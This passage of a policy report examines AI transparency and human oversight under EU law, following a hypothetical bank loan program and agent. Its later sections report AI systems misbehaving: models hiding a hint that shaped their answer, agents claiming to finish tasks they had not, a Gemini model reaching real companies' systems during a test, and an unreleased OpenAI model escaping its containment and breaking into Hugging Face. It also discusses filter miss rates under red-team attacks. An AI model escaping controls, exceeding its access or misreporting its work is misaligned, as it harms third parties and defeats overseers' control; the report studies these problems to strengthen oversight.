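| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
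| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by ten points, even though participants clicked on them only about 28% of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that benefit. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, for example by claiming that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and then giving populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

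More polished explanations have not done better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict students' grades or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o. Neither neutral nor persuasive written explanations changed their accuracy. The neutral explanations made people follow the AI more, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came when the AI was wrong.

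Other experiments had different results. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong verdicts. Participants reported using the explanations less when the AI was wrong (48.1% of the time) than when it was right (55.5%), the opposite of what an overseer should do. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people recovered from AI errors best with explanations in one task and worst with them in another, where the differences were not statistically significant.

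Medical researchers have seldom tested how AI explanations affect safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 51 studies, only six of which tested this explicitly. Explanations helped in two, did harm in two, made no difference in one and had mixed effects in one. In one of the harmful cases, clinicians followed the AI on 86% of the images it had misclassified. Both successful designs aimed to make clinicians stop and think, one by adding friction and the other by presenting contrasting explanations. Explanations may also fail to reveal bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

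One likely reason is that the explanation comes from the same system that made the mistake. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well readers can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones after reading its justifications. The score averages readers' success across four groups of answers, based on whether the answer was right or wrong and whether it was easy or hard to judge without the justification. More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. Most of the readers were AI models. In a small check, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one.

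Zhu and colleagues improved the score by adding new information, either from comparing several of the model's attempts at the same problem or from an outside fact-check. Changing the style of the justification or adding statements of confidence did not improve the score. This fits the result on sources. A loan officer will probably get more from a link to the applicant's last three years of accounts than from a fluent paragraph about irregular income.

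The AI Act is compatible with this conclusion. Articles 13 and 14 require that deployers and overseers be able to interpret a system's output, but neither article treats an explanation as proof that they can. The test with planted errors can show whether the explanation on a particular screen helps, if the provider compares officers who see it with officers who do not. Measuring only overall accuracy is not enough, because by that measure the explanations in the car experiment would have appeared to improve oversight.

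### Do simple models perform worse?

A provider can use a model that people can read directly instead of explaining a complicated one afterwards. The usual objection is that simple models make more mistakes. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complexity, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the "Occam dilemma". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected the idea as a "myth" in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

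Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when data are noisy, some simple models are likely to be about as accurate as complex ones. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that no application form contains, such as losing a job next year. A complex model can't predict these events either, and if it is fitted too closely to past cases, it will treat accidents as patterns. Many different models therefore end up about equally accurate, which Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". When many models perform equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

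The evidence on lending is good. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, tested several types of model on loan data from FICO, the US credit-scoring company:

| Model | Correct predictions of default |
|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (complex) | 72.3% |
| Eight-layer neural network (complex) | 72.2% |
| Logistic regression (simple) | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% |
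| Single decision tree with seven end points (simple) | about 72% |

The complex models had no advantage, and the ranking means little because results vary by around two points between test samples. FICO released the data for a competition on explaining black boxes, and the organisers thought that no interpretable model could match a black box on it. The borrowers were unusually risky, so the result may not carry over exactly to a bank's ordinary customers.

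The models also reached similar accuracy while relying on different information. The boosted trees relied most on an outside risk score, logistic regression on the share of available credit borrowers were using, and the additive model on recent applications for credit. Two banks with equally accurate models could therefore truthfully give the same applicant different reasons for a refusal, because each reason describes how a model reached its result and does not establish why the applicant might default.

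Tests on other data gave similar results, with small losses in accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compared models on 55 data sets and found interpretable versions within 0.12 percentage points of the comparable opaque version. The best opaque model in the same family scored 83.33%, against 82.87% for an interpretable one. That difference was not statistically significant, but if real it would mean 460 more errors in 100,000 decisions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 methods on 216 data sets and found that the ones designed to be as compact as possible also took much longer to train.

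Readable models can even improve accuracy, because they let people find mistakes in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers who could read the simple model helped correct the records behind it.

The provider of a loan program may not face the choice between accuracy and explainability that the 2019 ethics guidelines anticipated. The AI Act does not require an interpretable model, but providers must document their technical trade-offs. An authority could reasonably ask a provider that chose a black-box model to show how much worse its best simple model performed.

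#### Can people rely on a language model's stated reasoning?

Rudin accepts that large neural networks dominate work with images and language. A bank that wants AI to read an applicant's business plan will need a model far too large for anyone to read through. However, the model can write out its reasoning step by step in a "chain of thought".

A model's stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produced its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put a hint in the question, and models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The paper also notes that stated reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task.

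*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one step of their reasoning at a time. If the answer stayed the same, the model did not need that step. By this measure, most general-purpose models produced largely "decorative" reasoning, meaning steps they did not need. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, needed 74–88% of its steps on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Newer models may do better or worse, and an unnecessary step can still be true. Because results vary by task, a bank cannot assume that a model that reasons faithfully about arithmetic will do so about business plans.

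A more demanding test of an explanation is whether it predicts what would change the answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviour in language models, edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses to see what caused it. One model misread a short piece of code 26 times in 30. After the system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30, which showed that the names had caused it.

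The researchers then asked AI agents to predict the effect of such edits, with and without three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers also ran the system on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. The tools may still be useful elsewhere, because the main tests used two fairly small open models and the tools have helped to uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

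A bank can avoid much of this problem by testing the edit directly. It could submit the same business plan 30 times with the owner's original name and 30 times with another, then compare the recommendations. The result does not depend on the model's account of its own reasoning, but it covers only the changes somebody thought to test.

### Can disclosure help attackers or let people game the system?

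Suppose a loan program approves only applicants above a certain income, somewhere between €20,000 and €84,000. If the provider publishes the cut-off, a fraudster with forged payslips needs only one application. If it is secret, the fraudster can still narrow it down by sending applications that differ only in income, halving the range each time. Six answers narrow the range from €64,000 to €1,000.

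Real programs combine many factors and take longer to probe, but secrecy protects them only as long as outsiders cannot easily test them. A bank would gain more by limiting repeat applications or confirming income with the employer, because these measures still work after the cut-off leaks.

Honest applicants can also respond to disclosure. If they learn that the program marks down anyone with more than two recent applications for credit, some will wait a few months before applying. Their finances have not improved, so the program loses a warning sign. But if they learn that it marks down applicants with large debts, and they pay some of their debt off, they become safer borrowers, which is good for them and the bank.

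Providers should therefore prefer factors that applicants can improve only by becoming more likely to repay. The Rashomon effect makes this easier. The additive model in the FICO test relied most on recent applications for credit, and people can choose when to apply. A provider worried about gaming could look for an equally accurate model that gives more weight to years of payment history, and could then disclose more about that model.

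Secrecy also creates safety risks, because people cannot guard against a flaw they do not know about. If the program always accepts one kind of forged payslip, the bank's loan officers need to know at once, but a public warning would bring in more forgeries. Security researchers often tell the developer about a flaw first and publish it after a fix. The same timing would suit AI, with the provider telling banks and the regulator immediately and the public once the program can detect the forgery.

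Whether transparency helps or harms also depends on the type of information. Refusal rates of 4% for salaried and 15% for self-employed borrowers are useful to applicants and campaigners but of little use to a forger, while the exact rules of a fraud filter would mainly help forgers. The AI Act separates such information by audience. Deployers get the system's known risks in the instructions for use, and Article 78 requires authorities to protect security interests when they handle confidential material. Frontier model developers make a similar distinction when they publish safety reports with some passages removed.

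A provider may still cite security to hide embarrassing results. To guard against this, an authority can ask the provider what an attacker could do with the specific detail it wants to withhold. If the provider cannot describe an attack, security is a poor reason to withhold that detail.

### How far do trade secrets limit the right to an explanation?

In the leading EU case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment, but the agency cited a trade secret and refused to add to what it had already told CK.

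The agency had also given her misleading information. It said that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite result. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce that ruling, but the city decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had given her nothing further.

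CK challenged the city's decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held in February that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, so that they can contest the result.

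In the Austrian case, the Court ruled that a company does not meet its duty to explain merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also cannot refuse to explain because the system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An expert in the case had instead proposed that the agency disclose the formula, the value it gave each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after the assessment.

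A bank could tell a refused loan applicant, "With two years of accounts instead of one, the program would have recommended approval." The bank can test that statement by running the program again, which makes it more reliable than a language model's description of its own reasoning. The statement reveals little of the formula, but many applicants who compare their letters could work out part of the rule. It also doesn't address whether asking for two years of accounts is fair.

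If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. EU countries cannot settle the matter in advance, so Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake.

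The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation when a human makes the final decision. Under Article 86, the affected person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the part that a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

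| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Fully automated, including a score that largely determines the result | A deployer's decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The deployer |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

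A bank therefore cannot avoid giving explanations by adding a loan officer to the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant will usually rely on one right or the other. The bank will often need the provider's help to answer, so its contract should require that help. The Court has not decided whether its procedure for trade secrets also applies under Article 86, though it would be odd if involving a loan officer let a bank withhold more information.

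Regulators need far more information than applicants do, and Article 78 lets them obtain it without publishing it. It requires them to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it once it is no longer needed. These duties limit what a regulator may do with a provider's documents, but they do not entitle the provider to withhold them.

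This arrangement is slow when a company resists. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court's judgment, and her case then went back to Vienna for a decision. Someone who needs a phone or a mortgage will have looked elsewhere long before then. The judgment will help people mainly if companies start to give tested, accurate explanations without a lawsuit.

### When do records and bias checks threaten privacy?

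A log that allows a regulator to reconstruct a credit refusal contains the applicant's income, debts and payment history. If a bank keeps these logs longer, it is more likely to be able to answer a late complaint, but a hacker could also steal more data. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in the text that Osborne Clarke marked up, leaves the GDPR in force for personal data that organisations process under the Act. If banking law allows it, a bank could keep full logs for a limited period and then keep only a shorter record of the recommendation, the main factors and the final decision.

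The log also records when an officer opened each file, how long they spent on it and whether they overruled the program. A manager could use this to find officers who approve everything without looking, but also to press officers to work faster or stop disagreeing with the program. Officers who know a manager counts their overrides may be even more reluctant to challenge the bank's guidelines than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were.

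Individual records are a poor measure of performance. Suppose an officer reviews 200 files a month, the program is wrong in 2% of them, and the officer catches 60% of its errors. That is 2.4 errors caught a month on average. By chance alone, the officer will catch one or none in about three months out of ten and four or more in about two months out of ten, so a manager who ranked officers on these figures would mostly reward luck.

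Pooled results avoid this problem and don't require names. The bank could replace each officer's name with a code and let only an auditor match codes to names, for example after a complaint. The law sometimes requires a named record, as it does for people who verify a match in remote biometric identification. The bank or police force can still restrict who sees that record and for what purpose. Article 2(11) also allows EU countries to give workers stronger protection when employers use AI.

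Bias checks raise a harder problem, because they may need data on ethnic origin. A provider without such data can guess from surnames or postcodes, but wrong guesses hide part of the gap between groups. Suppose the program wrongly refuses 15% of creditworthy applicants from a minority and 5% of all other creditworthy applicants. Of the creditworthy applicants the provider labels as minority, 70% belong to the minority, as do 5% of those it labels as majority. The provider will then measure wrongful refusal rates of 12% and 5.5%, a gap of 6.5 percentage points, when the true gap is 10. If the provider's limit were 8 points, the program would pass when it should fail.

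Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data in such a case, on the strict conditions described earlier. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the European Union justifies this by saying that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest, since bias can lead to discrimination. It extended the permission to deployers because they can introduce bias too, and to systems outside the high-risk class, such as tools that score applications for public permits, because these can also do harm. Providers can use the permission before the high-risk duties start, so they can look for bias now and correct it before December 2027.

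Even with this permission, a bank that has never recorded ethnic origin would have to ask its customers, some of whom will wonder whether their answers could affect their loans. It could have an independent body survey volunteers, match their answers to the program's recommendations and return only the totals. The bank would then learn the size of the gap without learning anyone's ethnic origin. Volunteers may differ from other customers, though, so the result would still be somewhat uncertain.

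### Giving each audience a different level of detail

These conflicts are easier to manage if the provider and the bank do not have to choose between full secrecy and full publication. Under tiered disclosure, each audience gets the detail it needs for its own task. For the loan program, the tiers could look like this:

| Audience | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The program's purpose, the types of data it uses, refusal rates by group, totals of complaints and corrections | The formula, fraud rules, individual files |
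| A refused applicant | The data used about them, the main reasons, a tested change that would have altered the result, a route to complain | Other people's data, the full formula |
| The bank and its officers | The instructions for use, examples of past wrong refusals, links to the evidence in each file | Source code, training data about other lenders' customers |
| The regulator | Technical documentation, test data, logs, and source code if other tests are not enough | Data it does not need for its task |
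| Vetted researchers | Decisions and repayments without names, in a secure facility, and the chance to run test applications | Names, or copies to take away |

When the program wrongly recommends refusing a self-employed applicant, the bank's officer sees a warning that the program does badly on such applicants, and a link to the accounts. If the officer still refuses the loan, the applicant learns that a second year of accounts would have changed the recommendation, and can send it in. The regulator can repeat the test that produced the 15% figure. A researcher can examine whether the gap remains among borrowers with the same income and debts, and publish the answer. Of these people, only the regulator might need the fraud rules.

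The regulator should also check that the tiers agree. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK an account of her credit standing that contradicted the assessment behind the refusal, and she could not have discovered the contradiction from that account alone. A regulator that compared a sample of refusal letters with the logs would find such contradictions.

EU law already provides most of these tiers. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also requires providers to register a program like this in a public database, with its instructions for use and a short description of its data and logic. The main gap is access for researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act creates no similar right for high-risk systems.

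Critics can object that the public still has to trust the regulator. If the regulator reads the important documents in confidence and announces that the program is acceptable, outsiders can't tell whether it examined them carefully, lacked the staff to do so, or gave in to a large bank. The Austrian case makes this a serious objection. The City of Vienna accepted Dun & Bradstreet's explanation as sufficient, and the problem came to light only because CK went back to court.

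Defenders of tiered disclosure can reply that the public doesn't need every document to check the regulator. The regulator can publish how many systems it inspected, which tests it ran, what it found and why it kept each category of information secret. Applicants can compare their explanations, and journalists can submit matched test applications where the law permits. Courts can see the confidential file when somebody challenges a decision. Full publication would also be a weak check, since few people could understand the source code. It would also expose the customers whose data the logs contain.

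This reply depends heavily on who selects the researchers and whether their findings can be blocked. If the regulator can do both, the public again has to rely on the regulator's word. An independent body would have to choose the researchers, and the regulator and the provider could ask them to remove personal data and security details but not their conclusions.

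## How can people oversee AI agents that act faster than anyone can review?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning and taking a series of actions without a person directing each one. The loan program described so far only makes a recommendation. Suppose the bank replaces it with an agent that collects an applicant's documents, checks them against outside records, asks for missing papers, assesses the application and sends the decision. If each application takes about 40 actions and the bank receives 250 a day, the agent takes about 10,000 actions a day.

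### What changes when a system acts

At 30 seconds per action, reviewing one day's work would take about 83 hours, so the bank would need ten full-time reviewers. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem. Having a person approve every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while someone who looks only at overall patterns may not notice a harm until after it has happened.

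Speed makes errors harder to contain. An agent that runs day and night at this rate takes about seven actions a minute. If a faulty update makes it misread payslips, and an employee needs ten minutes to notice and stop it, the agent will take about 70 more actions. Errors are also more likely in long sequences of actions. If the agent gets one action in 200 wrong, and the errors are independent, about 18% of applications will contain at least one error.

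Some actions look harmless separately but cause harm together. The loan agent could ask an applicant for a missing document, then for another, then for a newer copy of the first. Each request is reasonable, but an applicant who receives nine of them may give up, and the bank will have no refusal on record. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads from a database and then sends an email outside the company. The agent may have permission to do both, but together the two actions can leak confidential data.

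*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real, low-stakes case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. The machine had lost money by the end of the month, although few of these sales would have alarmed a reviewer who saw them one at a time.

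Agents can also cause harm together. A financial company may have one agent that works on confidential deals and another that trades, and it must keep their information separate. If the first delegates a task to the second, the exchange can break that separation even though each agent stays within its own permissions. The company can detect this by combining the two agents' records. When the agents belong to different companies, perhaps nobody has all the records, and Kaptein and colleagues leave this problem open.

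### Reviewing only what a filter flags

The bank could use a filter, a second program that checks every action and sends suspicious ones to an employee. Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 actions are harmful. The table compares full review with two settings of the filter.

| | Review everything | Filter flags 2% | Filter flags 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions to review | 10,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Hours at 30 seconds each | 83 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
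| Harmful actions the reviewer sees | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Harmful actions the reviewer never sees | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of reviewed actions that are harmful | 0.1% | 4% | 1.8% |

At the 2% setting, one employee can review all 200 alerts in under two hours. But 192 of them are false alarms, and two harmful actions never reach the employee. A perfect reviewer can therefore stop only eight harmful actions, and one who recognises 60% of them, like the loan officer in the earlier model, would stop about five. Flagging more actions would send the employee one more harmful action and 299 more false alarms, and an employee who has just dismissed fifty false alarms may read the next alert less carefully.

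The bank needs to know how much the filter misses, and it can't learn that from the alerts. An employee could read a random sample of the actions the filter did not flag, but reading 500 a day would take more than four hours and turn up a missed harmful action only about once every ten days. It is much faster to plant known harmful actions in a test copy of the system, similar to how the bank can plant errors to test its loan officers. But planted actions cover only the kinds of harm somebody has thought of, so the bank still needs some random checks.

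### How carefully do people read requests for approval?

Many agents ask users for permission before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best data so far on this problem comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission requests. This does not prove that they approve them unread, because most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session one ordinary request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic also ran the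 same commands through "auto mode", a filter that blocks risky actions and lets the rest go ahead. The published figures imply these results:

| | Filter blocked the command | Filter allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the filter stopped 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught just six of the 116 commands the filter allowed. If that held elsewhere, a person clicking through every request would catch few of a filter's mistakes.

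Anthropic sells the tool and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files an agent might delete. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many safe commands each side blocked. The testers were approving a stream of mostly routine requests, so the result may not apply to an employee who reads a short list of alerts.

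Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety. Still, people may find a plan easier to judge than the thirtieth command in a row, because it describes what the agent is trying to do. But an agent can depart from its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

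Frequent approval requests can also lead people to turn oversight off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks disabled. Requiring approval for every action may therefore result in less review than requiring it occasionally.

Mitchell and colleagues add a problem that develops more slowly, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A loan officer who has spent two years only approving an agent's work may no longer be able to assess a difficult application. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue, and preserve their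 professional skills. They also recommend that developers build in pauses where a decision needs thought. The bank could, for example, have each officer process a few applications a week without the agent.

### Controls that do not need a person at every step

The bank can save its officers' attention for actions that are hard or impossible to undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as emails to outsiders, financial transactions and changes to live databases. It argues that a person must be able to step in beforehand if reviewing such actions afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk. If the loan agent proposes 50 refusals a day and an officer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take a little over eight hours, about one person's working day. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with any work that does not depend on the officer's answer,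 so the bank has less reason to cut the review short.

Limits on permissions prevent some actions altogether. An agent that summarises emails needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. Nannini and colleagues stress that the limit must sit outside the model, in the software that connects it to other systems. An instruction such as "do not delete files" only makes deletion less likely, because the model may not follow it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's September 2026 statement that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. A test environment with no connection to outside systems would have prevented that.

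Permissions usually don't depend on what the agent has already done, so they cannot distinguish a harmless email from one that follows a search of confidential files. Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each action in light of all the actions that led to it. Every rule takes four inputs: the agent's identity, its actions so far, the action it proposes next, and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The rule returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the proposed action would break it. For example, a rule on outside emails could base this probability on the most sensitive data the agent has read. If that data is a payment history, rated 4 out of 5 for sensitivity, any outside email the agent then proposes scores 4/5, or 0.8.

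The system combines the scores of all its rules into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Two rules that return 0.8 and 0.5 give a combined score of 0.9. Depending on the score, the system lets the action pass, pauses it so that a person can decide or the agent can get a hint, or blocks it and ends the task. The organisation chooses thresholds that allow as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations below a set limit. It has to consider useful work because blocking every action would also meet the limit.

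If twenty rules each give a 5% chance of a violation, the formula combines them into a score of 64%, so a bank that keeps adding sensible rules may block ordinary work. The scores also need to be real probabilities, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has enough labelled records of agents' behaviour to calibrate them. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a system. The basic idea does not depend on the formula. A plain rule that the agent may not ask one applicant for documents more than three times would have stopped it from making nine requests.

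Automatic stops are useful when the bank can say in advance what should trigger them. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents often work in situations nobody anticipated, and that some actions have effects that can't be undone. Stopping the loan agent halfway through a batch could leave some applicants with a decision and others without one, so the bank needs staff who can take over. Where the law requires controls, Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking the agent if the checking system fails.

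Later audits can find patterns that no single check reveals, such as self-employed applicants abandoning their applications twice as often as others. An auditor should compare the agent's reports with the bank's records, because agents can report finishing tasks that they have not finished, as happened in tests cited by Nannini and colleagues. If the path rules always give the same result for the same inputs, the auditor can also rerun them to see why an action went ahead.

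These measures work only if the bank knows which agent took each action. Kaptein and colleagues propose giving each agent a record of its purpose, owner, risk class and tools, with a digital fingerprint that changes whenever somebody alters the agent's definition. Nannini and colleagues suggest issuing credentials for one action at a time and logging whether a user or the agent started it. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents, after asking for comments on topics including agent identity. A shared way of identifying agents would help most when agents from several companies interact, because the bank could then at least trace a wrong income figure to the agent that supplied it.

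### Does the EU's oversight duty fit agents?

The AI Act does not define agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. A high-risk agent will therefore have to meet the same requirements as any other high-risk system. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

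Many agents are not high-risk. A coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk list, so Article 14 mostly does not apply to the product that provides the best data on approvals. The loan agent is on the list because it assesses creditworthiness. The bank could not avoid the rules by dividing the agent's work among several smaller agents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines treat systems whose outputs feed into one decision as a single system when classifying them.

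Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It also lists what overseers must be able to do, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this list assumes control that is hard to establish over agents. Overseers would have to understand the agent's behaviour as it happens, and it would have to be technically possible to stop or reverse its actions. Providers often build agents on another company's model, and may know too little about that model to explain to a bank how the agent will behave.

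They also see a gap in the deployer's duties. The bank, as deployer, must appoint competent overseers but, on their reading, need not implement the oversight measures the provider designed. This reading seems too pessimistic when the provider's instructions are specific, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow them. It is more convincing when the only instruction is that "a competent employee should supervise the agent".

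Baum and colleagues think Article 14 can fit agents if people do more of the oversight before and after the agent acts. The bank would first write down the agent's rules, priorities and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a person. After each period of use, staff would inspect what the agent did and revise the rules. The draft European standard on oversight leaves some room for this approach, with a clause on cases where people cannot feasibly intervene in real time. It is legally unclear whether a bank that extensively rewrites an agent's rules would "substantially modify" it and so take on the provider's duties.

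### Should automatic monitoring count as human oversight?

One position is that the oversight duty should bar high-risk uses that no person can follow. In partial support, Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent that builds up memory or finds new uses for its tools may gradually stop behaving like the version the provider assessed. If the provider cannot trace this drift, it cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy and logs. They conclude that such high-risk agents cannot lawfully go on the EU market. The amendment postponed the duties after they wrote in April 2026, so the bar would apply to a loan agent from December 2027.

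Supporters can apply this reasoning to the overseer as well as the provider. Article 14 refers to "natural persons", and someone who cannot follow an agent's actions has little basis for stopping it. Such an overseer could easily become the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the agent's failures. A firm bar would give providers a reason to build slower agents with fewer, clearer steps. In November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission on science and ethics took a milder line. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that they called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

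The opposing position is that well-tested automatic monitoring should count as oversight because it can work better than a person. In Anthropic's experiment, a law requiring human review would have stopped 143 dangerous commands, while the filter stopped 937. Article 14 could also allow this if, as Bauer argues, it doesn't require a person to be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that real monitoring with the power to intervene can protect people better than an official who approves every decision without scrutiny.

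Oversight then depends on what "well-tested" means. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's filter with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the filter, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be much lower, but it could also be higher for a kind of harm that the test didn't cover. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. The filter looks for dangerous commands, so a bank cannot assume that a similar one would recognise an unfair refusal.

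Baum and colleagues warn that written rules, inspection schedules and dashboards can create an "illusion of control" if nobody uses them to change what the agent does. This objection also applies to their own proposal. For example, even an excellent filter would give a bank little control over an agent if the employee who receives the alerts closes every one without acting on it.

The wording of Article 14 partly supports each position. It requires people to be able to oversee the system, so a filter without human oversight would not comply. But it does not require anyone to read every action, so people could use a filter as one of their tools for overseeing an agent. An authority could then ask the provider for the filter's miss rate on each serious harm in its risk assessment, preferably measured by an outside tester. It could also ask the bank to show that its staff can act on an alert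 in time.

The loan agent could probably meet these conditions. A filter could monitor the agent as it collects documents, and an officer could still decide the 50 refusals a day. An agent that adjusts a patient's drug dose every few seconds is a harder case because the patient may be harmed before anyone reads the alert. If no doctor can follow the adjustments and the provider cannot show how often its monitoring misses a dangerous dose, an authority would have good grounds under Article 14 to keep the agent off the market.

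## How do rules for frontier models combine safety with disclosure?

The company that sells the loan agent probably licensed the general-purpose language model inside it from a company such as OpenAI or Google, which supplies the same model to hospitals, schools and millions of private users. The seller can tell a bank which files a loan officer should read, but the model's provider cannot give an instruction like that, because the next request may come from a loan officer, a student or someone planning a cyberattack, and usually no trained overseer is watching.

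Harm can also start before anyone outside the company uses the model. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞. No bank or hospital could have prevented this, because the model had not been released to them.

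Laws on frontier models require the developer to manage the risks, report to an authority and publish part of what it finds. Because a general-purpose model has no single use, the laws mostly use the amount of training computation to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York start at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties but fall under neither state law. A company can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

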